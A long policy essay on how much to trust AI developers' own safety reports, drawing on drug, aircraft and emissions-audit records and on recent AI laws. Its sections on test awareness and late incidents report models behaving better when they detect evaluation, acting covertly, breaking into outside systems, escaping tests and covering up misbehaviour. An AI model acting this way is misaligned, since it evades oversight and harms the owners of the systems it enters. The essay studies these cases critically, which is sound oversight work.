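Audits vary widely in how much they check. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that look beyond the AI model to the larger system it is part of. About two thirds proposed or described a method without applying an existing one. Davis, Martin and Moon note that aerospace audits are supposed to use independent outside auditors, follow a set standard and test the whole system if that is what might fail. Many AI audits do not meet these conditions, and the approval of the 737 MAX did not fully meet them either.

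Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels to show these differences. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers should aim for this level soon. At the third and fourth levels, auditors take progressively less for granted.

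METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began nine months later, looks closer to the second level than the first. Such an arrangement would probably not catch a company prepared to do what Volkswagen did, because METR's team sees Anthropic's systems through accounts and equipment that Anthropic provides. A company willing to destroy documents would presumably also be willing to hide a system. Only a fourth-level audit could rule out a hidden system, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make such audits feasible.

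They also want audit findings to carry an expiry condition, because a change to a model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. An aircraft design stays much the same after approval, but an AI company may update a model or the software around it at any time. METR's conclusion about Anthropic's models as of July 15 does not cover whatever Anthropic has built since.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

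Brundage and colleagues recommend fixed terms for audits, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence that such arrangements matter. Large polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, often too little to cover the cost of real measurements.

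Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the ordinary system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians remeasured emissions at some of the factories to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

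Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are soot and dust. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Out of 100 factories, then, 59 were over the limit but auditors passed 93. If the auditors passed all 41 of the clean ones, they must also have passed 52 of the 59 dirty ones, or 88 percent. The likelihood ratio of a passing report was:

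1 / 0.88 = 1.1

These reports were almost worthless as evidence, even though they came from outside professionals with measuring instruments. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The factories also reduced their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting most.

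The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, the central fund and the second measurements each contributed to the improvement. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the reading has a strong reason to be honest no matter who pays. Repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again the next week and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can check a judgment that catastrophic risk is "low" in the same way.

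AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic said it would prefer evaluations to be funded eventually by a pool of several contributors or by government, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work (春夏冬). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which gives Accenture a large commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic is discussing a different arrangement with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money for some of the embedded work. METR can probably afford this, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

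Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult for now because so few organizations can do the work. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. A government could start by choosing evaluators from a short list, or by paying a second team to repeat part of an assessment.

### Models that recognize a test

Gujarat's reforms would not have caught Volkswagen, and similar reforms would not catch an AI model that can tell when someone is testing it.

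Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in several ways, including by asking models directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. Much stronger models have come out since, and they are unlikely to be worse at this.

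A model that can correctly say whether it is being tested when asked may not consider the question on its own, so developers also search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such remarks in about 13 percent of conversations in one set of automated tests. This count can be too low, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

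Neither method shows whether recognizing the test changes what the model does. To find out, researchers have to alter the model's belief that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of internal activity that it had linked to the idea of being tested, and misbehavior increased somewhat in some tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in OpenAI models. The researchers trained the models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore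 disappear in ordinary use.

The problem has already made one outside evaluation inconclusive. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehavior in an early version of the model. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. Apollo was right to give little weight to a pass that a misaligned model would be about as likely to get as an aligned one, and its doubts were more useful to publish than the pass itself.

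A model that behaves better when it detects a test resembles a car with a defeat device, but this can happen without any engineer intending it. During training, a developer rewards the model for behaving well in many artificial situations. If none of them looks real, a model that learns to behave well only in situations that look artificial gets the same full reward as one that learns to behave well everywhere.

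This changes how outsiders could discover the behavior. California's regulator could question Volkswagen's employees until one of them admitted what the software did. Possibly no one at an AI company knows that its model behaves this way, so the company could sincerely deny it and still be selling such a model. Outsiders also couldn't look for a single piece of code, because the behavior is spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model.

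AI evaluators do have an advantage over emissions testers because they can invent new tests cheaply and don't have to publish them. Suppose a bad model recognizes nine of every ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. Each test then has a 5 percent chance of catching it. The table shows how likely the model is to pass a whole series of tests, and the likelihood ratio if a good model always passes.

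| Number of different tests | Chance that the bad model passes them all | Likelihood ratio of a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 170 |

A hundred varied tests would be strong evidence against this particular model. The calculation assumes that the model's chance of recognizing one test doesn't depend on whether it recognized the others. This is optimistic, because tests written by the same team tend to share a style, with tidy file names, invented companies and conveniently placed opportunities to misbehave. If the model has learned that style, a hundred tests provide little more evidence than one.

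Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. A model may be most dangerous when it thinks nothing around it is real, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which polluted least when they detected a test.

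### Incidents that came out late

Tests can mislead, which makes reports of what models do in actual use more valuable, as they are for self-driving cars. But outsiders usually learn of an AI incident only when the company tells them, and that can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

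The maker of a self-driving car would have had five days to report a serious crash after learning of it. A fair judgment of OpenAI's delay likewise depends on when the company realized what its agent had done. Unlike a crash, an agent's entry into a computer system may go unnoticed, and the system's owner may not know whose agent it was.

Anthropic's four incidents show how long even a willing company can take to find its own failures. The company publicly described three of them on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found its mistake before METR's staff had discovered anything, because it had to prepare its records for someone else to read.

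The July announcement may have been entirely sincere, but its readers would have believed that there were three incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It identified the same four incidents as serious, and no others. Reading 9.2 million records by hand is impractical, so some such method is unavoidable, but it means that an Anthropic model decided which of the Anthropic models' actions deserved a human's attention. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and advised companies to protect the tools that record their agents' actions as carefully as their most critical systems.

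## Where frontier AI differs from the three industries

People checking a claim about a drug or a car have aids that don't exist for AI, such as a legal limit to compare a result with or a regulator that holds the maker's data. But a drug trial costs millions, while anyone with a laptop can test a released AI model, and some AI developers publish embarrassing findings about their own products. Judging AI developers by the older industries' record may therefore be too generous in some respects and too harsh in others.

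### No agreed measure of safety

The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, argues that drug regulators face a fairly simple question. They decide whether a drug works by an agreed end point, such as a fall in a depression score. Diesel cars have a legal limit on nitrogen oxides. General-purpose AI has no comparable end point or limit, and its makers seldom make claims specific enough to test.

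New York's new law on frontier AI, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not set a probability above which a model is too dangerous to release. Each large developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

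The lack of agreed measures for AI should lower trust in any claim that a model is "safe" or that a risk is "low". A developer with a dangerous model can make such a claim almost as easily as one with a safe model, because no single measurement would prove it false. The problem is much smaller for narrow claims. If a developer reports that its model refused 98 of 100 requests in a public test, someone else can send the same 100 requests. Drug regulators argued for decades about what should count as evidence, so AI may also get agreed measures eventually.

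### No required approval and no full set of records

As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. An executive order that President Trump signed in June invites developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House said it was not overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", the law firm King & Spalding reported. CAISI, a federal testing center, also has voluntary agreements with developers to test models for national security risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

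Government testers with access to a model can run their own tests, but they don't necessarily see tests the developer ran and left out of its report. The FDA's files, by contrast, are valuable because they include the failures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government power to stop a release, but Congress has not passed such a law.

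California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way for developers to comply with it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Yes |
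| Must developers report serious incidents to the government? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks a developer's claims? | No routine audit | No routine audit | An auditor, once a year | The European Commission may |
| Must anyone approve a model before release? | No | No | No | No |

A company that signs the European code agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to withdraw a model. No American regulator has comparable powers over AI models in general.

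Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", but so far it has relied more on trust than on verification. The law firm Akerman found no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement but dropped it after negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

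Illinois kept its audit requirement, under which developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether the company obeyed its own policy, so a company with a weak policy can pass by following it. The company also hires the auditor, an arrangement that produced nearly worthless reports in Gujarat.

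New York's RAISE Act will forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue count as large, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption is fair, but it means the law is aimed at companies that deceive deliberately, as Volkswagen did, and would do little about an engineer who sincerely believes that a dangerous system will shut itself down.

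The lack of a regulator with full records should considerably lower trust in AI developers' safety reports. A developer that leaves out a bad result is less likely to get caught than a drug company was, even before companies had to register their trials.

### Unregistered tests and changing models

AI developers don't have to register their safety tests in advance, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests go unreported. Selective reporting could also be easier than it was in medicine, because a developer can often rerun a test in an afternoon, while a drug company can't afford to repeat a large trial until it gets a favorable result.

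A published safety policy is a partial substitute for a register, because it commits the developer to certain thresholds before the developer has the results. When a large developer materially changes its policy, New York will require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to move a threshold quietly after a model has crossed it. But the policy doesn't have to list every test, so the developer can still choose which results to emphasize.

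Even an accurate report can go out of date quickly. Suppose each update to a model or its safeguards has a 3 percent chance of undoing a particular safety finding. The chance that the finding still holds after 20 updates is:

0.97²⁰ = 0.54, or 54 percent

New York will require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer defines in its own policy what counts as substantial. Boeing strengthened MCAS without the FAA's certification engineers knowing, and an AI developer could similarly make an important change to a model without issuing a new report.

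Readers should therefore trust an AI safety report less as it gets older. But quick changes also have an advantage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for every customer at once, which carmakers never managed with the diesels they had already sold.

### Harms too rare to count

Waymo's crash record is convincing partly because ordinary crashes are common enough to count. The worst harms that people fear from AI may never happen, or may happen once. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. It would still have a 94 percent chance of getting through three years without one (0.98³), so the likelihood ratio of a clean three-year record is:

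1 / 0.94 = 1.06

Aircraft crashes are also rare, but airlines fly so often that a bad design can become apparent within months. A developer that underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe may not be proved wrong for years, which is another reason to trust developers' risk estimates less.

Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies incident reporting in nine industries and defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. American aviation has collected reports of such events for decades.

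A self-driving car company has to report a crash that does $1,000 of damage. New York's definition of a critical safety incident for frontier AI is much narrower. If someone steals a model, or its developer loses control of it, the event generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a government data portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt and it had not deceived its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions in the California and New York laws.

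Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York, whereas California allowed 15 days when it passed SB 53. The public will learn little from the reports in either state. New York exempts them from its public records law, and its first annual summary, due in 2028, will contain only anonymous, combined information. By contrast, crash reports for self-driving cars are public, so insurers' researchers could check Waymo's figures.

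### Testing a released model

Once an AI model goes on sale, outsiders can test it by typing questions into it, whereas testing diesel cars on the road took special equipment. If a developer claims that its model refuses to explain how to make a certain weapon, thousands of people can try to make it explain. The developer knows this, so it has a strong reason not to make a claim that outsiders could disprove in a week.

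This should raise trust in claims about how a released model responds to ordinary requests, and in benchmark scores that others can reproduce. It helps much less with claims about what a model would do in rare situations or in ones it recognizes as tests.

It does not help with a model that a company uses only internally. New York requires a public report when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Yet serious incidents can happen before a model has any customers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader should therefore give a claim about an internal model less weight than the same claim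 about a product on sale.

### Employees who leave and talk

Boeing's representatives kept their worries inside the company, and Daihatsu's falsified tests stayed secret for decades. AI researchers seem more willing to speak publicly. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Employees who move to a rival take what they know with them, even if they keep technical secrets, so it would be risky for a company to tell a lie that many of its employees know about.

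Experts also move between companies and the organizations that watch them. Since working on Singer's report about California's law, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. This spreads knowledge about how developers work, but it gives some critics a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

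Employees may have a lot to lose by speaking out. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. It dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

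Talkative staff should raise trust somewhat, mainly by making deliberate fraud harder to hide. They are less useful against mistakes that everyone in the company shares, because staff can't report a problem they haven't noticed.

### OpenAI's published incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Drug companies disclosed much less about their failed trials of the older antidepressants. A developer that always hid bad news would have published none of these cases, so their publication should raise trust in OpenAI at least a little.

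However, OpenAI may have chosen which cases to publish. Readers can't tell whether it found 20 and published 19, or found 200 and published the 19 mildest. Companies also have little choice about some disclosures. For example, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have told the public itself.

Ecologists who want to know how many animals they have missed use a method that could help. They catch and mark some animals, catch a second group later, and see how many of the second group already have marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders independently learn of 10 incidents at a company and find five of them on its published list of 19. The list seems to contain about half of all the incidents, so the estimated total is:

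19 × 10/5 = 38

The real total would probably be higher, because a company has the most reason to admit incidents that outsiders are likely to discover anyway. Still, a list that left out most of the incidents outsiders found would be a clear sign of selective reporting.

A count of AI incidents, like a count of car crashes, does not give a rate. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that readers of incident reports also need to know how much people use the system. OpenAI's 19 cases might have come from thousands of agent tasks or from billions. The cases are concentrated in May and June, perhaps because the agents behaved better afterward or because OpenAI needs several months to find and publish a case.

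Readers also can't rank developers by their incident counts, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes everything will look worse than one that doesn't search. A company that already discloses incidents benefits when its rivals have to do the same, which may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

Disclosure can expose a developer to costly lawsuits. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The lawsuit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state still has to prove this. An admission is more believable when it exposes a company to lawsuits, but this lawsuit also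 gives every developer a reason to admit less in future.

### Whether warnings are advertising

Some critics think that when a company warns that its AI is dangerous, it is really advertising the AI's power. They have a good case when the warning is about what the AI can do. A company that announces that its model can break into well-defended software is also telling customers that the model is very good with software, and investors that the company is ahead of its rivals.

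Outsiders often cannot check AI companies' warnings about the risks of AI. Gailmard and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised concerns in 2023 about AI and biological threats, but that the internal studies behind those concerns were not public. They also cite research on "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their AI to investors, and note that companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

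Anthropic's treatment of its model Mythos Preview is harder for the critics to explain as advertising. In April 2026 the company limited the model's release because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington, where the White House went on to support some safety measures. Anthropic got a lot of publicity, but it also gave up sales and attracted the government's attention. If it had only wanted to advertise, it could have made the same claim about the model and sold it to everyone.

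A warning can be both true and good for business, so what it is about matters more than why the developer gave it. A claim that a model has dangerous abilities is a claim about performance and, like any other, needs outside testing. It is not evidence of whether the developer's safeguards work. Admitting that an agent ignored its instructions, or that monitoring failed, is much worse advertising, because customers want products that follow instructions. Such an admission is therefore better evidence that a developer will publish bad news about safety.

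### Approval before release

People who want outside approval for AI models often point to the FDA. The AI Now Institute's analysis supplies much of the case for approval, though it focuses more on what the FDA makes companies disclose than on the agency's power to refuse a drug. The drug industry was once largely opaque, much like the AI market. The FDA changed this by requiring companies to do research and hand over their records, and the agency's own analysis sometimes contradicts the companies'.

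The institute also argues that drug regulation works partly because people outside the regulator also check drugs. Doctors have a duty to their patients, and insurers can question whether a drug is worth paying for. AI has few such checks. For example, an employer that buys software to monitor its workers has no professional duty to act in their interest, and the workers may not know about the software. An AI regulator would therefore have to catch more problems by itself.

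The main difficulty is that regulators have no agreed standard for approving or rejecting a model. Approval is also hard to apply to a product that may change the following week. The institute accepts that documentation could make development slower and more expensive, and that small companies may find disclosure harder than large ones do.

The drug record offers clearer support for requiring data than for requiring approval. Turner and his coauthors used the FDA's files to expose selective publication, while the FDA's approval process did not keep Vioxx off the market. But the two requirements are hard to separate, because drug companies hand over their data to get approval. A regulator that could not refuse to approve a model would need another way to make developers cooperate, such as the daily fines used to enforce crash reporting for self-driving cars.

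### Reporting harm after release

Gailmard and colleagues would start with adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects standard reports of harm from products already in use. They argue that many AI risks depend on how people use a model, so testers cannot foresee them all. The FDA's reporting systems can reveal a drug side effect that nobody predicted. Because an actual event triggers the report, a company has less freedom to decide what to mention than when it writes its own risk assessment.

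They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because requiring reports of everything would make the serious cases hard to find among the trivial ones. They would also protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, unless the company had been willfully negligent. Agencies could extend systems they already run, which matters when money is short. The federal AI testing institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

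Their proposal would produce the kind of record that made it possible to check Waymo's claims, but they acknowledge its limits. People can report only the harms they recognize, and someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that AI was involved. Reporting also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe unless it includes near misses.

Learning from incidents also conflicts with punishing them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely do both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer what they know. American aviation handles this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the voluntary system for reporting safety problems. The equivalent for AI would be to separate the office that collects voluntary reports from the one that sues developers.

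### Leaving the judgment to developers

Others would leave most safety decisions to the developers, who know their models best. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A government checklist might force developers to spend time on last year's dangers. Aviation is this side's best example, since American airlines had an excellent safety record in years when manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work.

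Nobody else has enough skilled people, which is a strong reason to let developers design and run many of the tests but a weaker reason to accept their conclusions. Boeing's representatives had detailed rules to apply, and when they got something wrong, independent investigators examined the crashes. AI developers largely write their own rules and have influenced the laws that govern them. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

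The FAA also delegates its power to certify aircraft, and it took part of that power back from Boeing in 2019. AI developers decide whether their models are safe enough to release because no American law gives that decision to anyone else. If a developer proved as unreliable as Boeing, no US regulator could simply take over the decision.

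## Turning the record into a discount on an AI safety claim

A developer's reassuring report on its own model deserves less trust than the same report from someone with nothing to gain. The drug, aircraft and car records can help estimate how much less. But the Boeing and Volkswagen cases are famous because something went wrong, so readers have to be careful about using them to estimate how often companies' safety reports mislead.

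### Famous failures and ordinary flights

We can't tell from famous failures how often a company's report is wrong, because they leave out the reports that were right. Congress doesn't hold hearings about an aircraft that a manufacturer's employees certified correctly.

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that they had investigated only Boeing's delegation program. The committee's staff memo *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that 79 organizations had FAA authority to do aircraft certification work in 2019. The best evidence about delegated certification therefore covers one of 79 programs, and investigators chose that one after two crashes.

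The record of U.S. airlines in the same period suggests the opposite. They had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, even though manufacturers' employees did much of the work of certifying the planes. According to the memo, there were more than 90 million flights in a decade. The passenger died in April 2018, when an engine failed on a Southwest Airlines flight and fragments broke a cabin window. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General told the Senate that it was the first such death in more than nine years.

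This record alone overstates how well delegation works. The count leaves out both MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes. But the FAA had approved the design, so anyone judging its certification system should include those 346 deaths.

Airline deaths also depend on much more than the design of the plane. From 2014 to 2018, African airlines had 1.03 fatal accidents per million flights and European airlines had 0.07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. Airlines on both continents fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so design can't explain most of this fifteenfold gap. The researchers point to lax oversight and poor performance by flight crews. By the same reasoning, well-trained American crews may have made up for weaknesses in some designs.

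The record also depends on which years are counted. A count that starts in 2010 leaves out a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 that killed 50 people. In January 2025 an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines jet near Washington, killing 67 people, 60 of them airline passengers, according to Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, blames failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The collision ended a long run of good years but has little to do with who certified the jet.

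A government panel, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, called the certification system effective in its *Official Report* (2020), partly because passenger deaths had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Flying has become much safer by any measure, but starting in 1996 exaggerates the improvement because two major crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, happened that year. The panel described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and it wasn't looking for hidden failures. The House staff's work had the opposite limitation, since they weren't looking for successes.

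The number of approvals would be a better denominator for judging certification. From 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued 1,127 type certificate data sheets, which describe approved designs, and 4,173 supplemental certificates for modifications. Delegated certification seems to cause disasters rarely, with one notorious failure among thousands of approvals. But the data don't support a precise rate, because many of those approvals were for minor changes and nobody has examined the rest as closely as the MAX.

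### How much fraud goes undetected

If some failures go undetected, counting only the known ones makes companies look more reliable than they are. Researchers can't count undetected cases directly, but an accounting scandal gave them a way to estimate the number.

In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to search the old accounts for trouble, as did journalists and investors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares these companies with the rest. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could reveal them but not deter them.

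If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the scrutiny had exposed every fraud among them, then:

usual detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of Andersen's clients exposed

For example, if 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's clients were found to have committed fraud, the usual detection rate would be one in three. The researchers' best estimate was about the same, at 0.33, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

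The researchers tested the first assumption, which looks doubtful given Andersen's involvement with Enron, using eight measures of fraud or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000. They found no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse. The second assumption is probably false, since even suspicious auditors miss some frauds. But any missed frauds would make the true detection rate lower, so one in three is best read as an upper limit.

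From this rate, Dyck and colleagues estimated that 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Of 1,000 such companies, 100 would be committing fraud, and about 33 of those would eventually get caught. Of the 967 companies that never get caught, 67 would be committing fraud, or about 7 percent. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of fraud only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

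These frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before a court ruled on intent. They also concern false statements to investors, mostly around the year 2000. Nobody has a similar estimate for false statements about product safety, which could be easier or harder to detect. Investigators start work on a crashed airliner within hours, but Daihatsu's oldest falsified test stayed secret for 34 years.

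It is also somewhat reassuring that, even with the hidden cases included, about nine in ten companies do not commit securities fraud in a given year. But Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41 percent of companies misstate their accounts in an average year, not counting simple clerical errors. An outsider reading a company's report should probably worry less about outright fraud than about mistakes that favor the company.

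### Choosing a reference class

Even with perfect figures for drugs, aircraft and cars, we would not know which of them to apply to an AI developer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 70-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 70-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each has a different death rate. Her chance of living to 80 seems to depend on which class her doctor looks up.

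Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of the rival theories of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. People often see it as a weakness only of the view that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional. The runner has one probability of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and these don't conflict. But he concedes that this doesn't tell her doctor which one to act on.

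Using the narrowest possible class doesn't solve the problem either, because a class that matches a person in every respect contains only that person. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, though not to solve it for any single case. For example, an insurer with a million customers can check whether its forecasts hold up among smokers, runners and people who are both. Frontier AI has only a few developers and a short series of safety reports, so nobody can yet run this kind of check on forecasts about them.

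The choice of class makes a very large difference. In the table, a good product is a trial that the FDA judged positive, a factory within the pollution limit, or a car that was clean on the road. The last column gives the probability that a product is good after a favorable report, for a reader who gave it a 50 percent chance beforehand.

| Reference class | Good products with a favorable report | Bad products with a favorable report | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
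|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles on newer antidepressants | 100% | 13% | 7.5 | 88% |
| Journal articles on older antidepressants | 97% | 31% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Gujarat auditors whom the factory chose and paid | 100% (assumed) | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Laboratory tests of diesels like Volkswagen's | About 100% | About 100% | 1 | 50% |

AI developers resemble more than one of these groups. Like the older drug companies, they can omit a bad result without leaving an obvious gap in a public register. They choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did, and some of their models can detect when they are being tested. But their released products face more outside testing than those of any of the four groups did.

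A reader can try several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. An office choosing software to summarize meetings might accept a model whether the figure is 50 or 88 percent, if the worst outcome is a bad summary. A hospital that would accept the model at 88 percent but reject it at 50 needs better evidence about this particular developer, because more thought about reference classes won't show which figure applies.

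### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration. It uses one real number, from drug trials, and several invented ones.

If an independent test passed 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be 90/20, or 4.5. A reader who started with even odds that a model was safe would, after a pass, put them at 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent.

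Now suppose the developer runs the same test and reports the result itself. It reports every pass correctly, but it also reports a share, s, of its failures as passes. It might do this by rerunning the test until the model passes, by giving most weight to a different measure, or by deciding that a failure was a technical fault. If s is 0.27, the developer reports a pass for 27 of every 100 failed tests.

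Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 for favorable efficacy results can suggest a value for s. If independent studies are favorable at a rate p, sponsored studies would be favorable at that rate plus the converted share of the failures:

sponsored rate = p + s(1 − p)

The risk ratio means that the sponsored rate is also 1.27p. Setting the two equal gives:

s = 0.27p/(1 − p)

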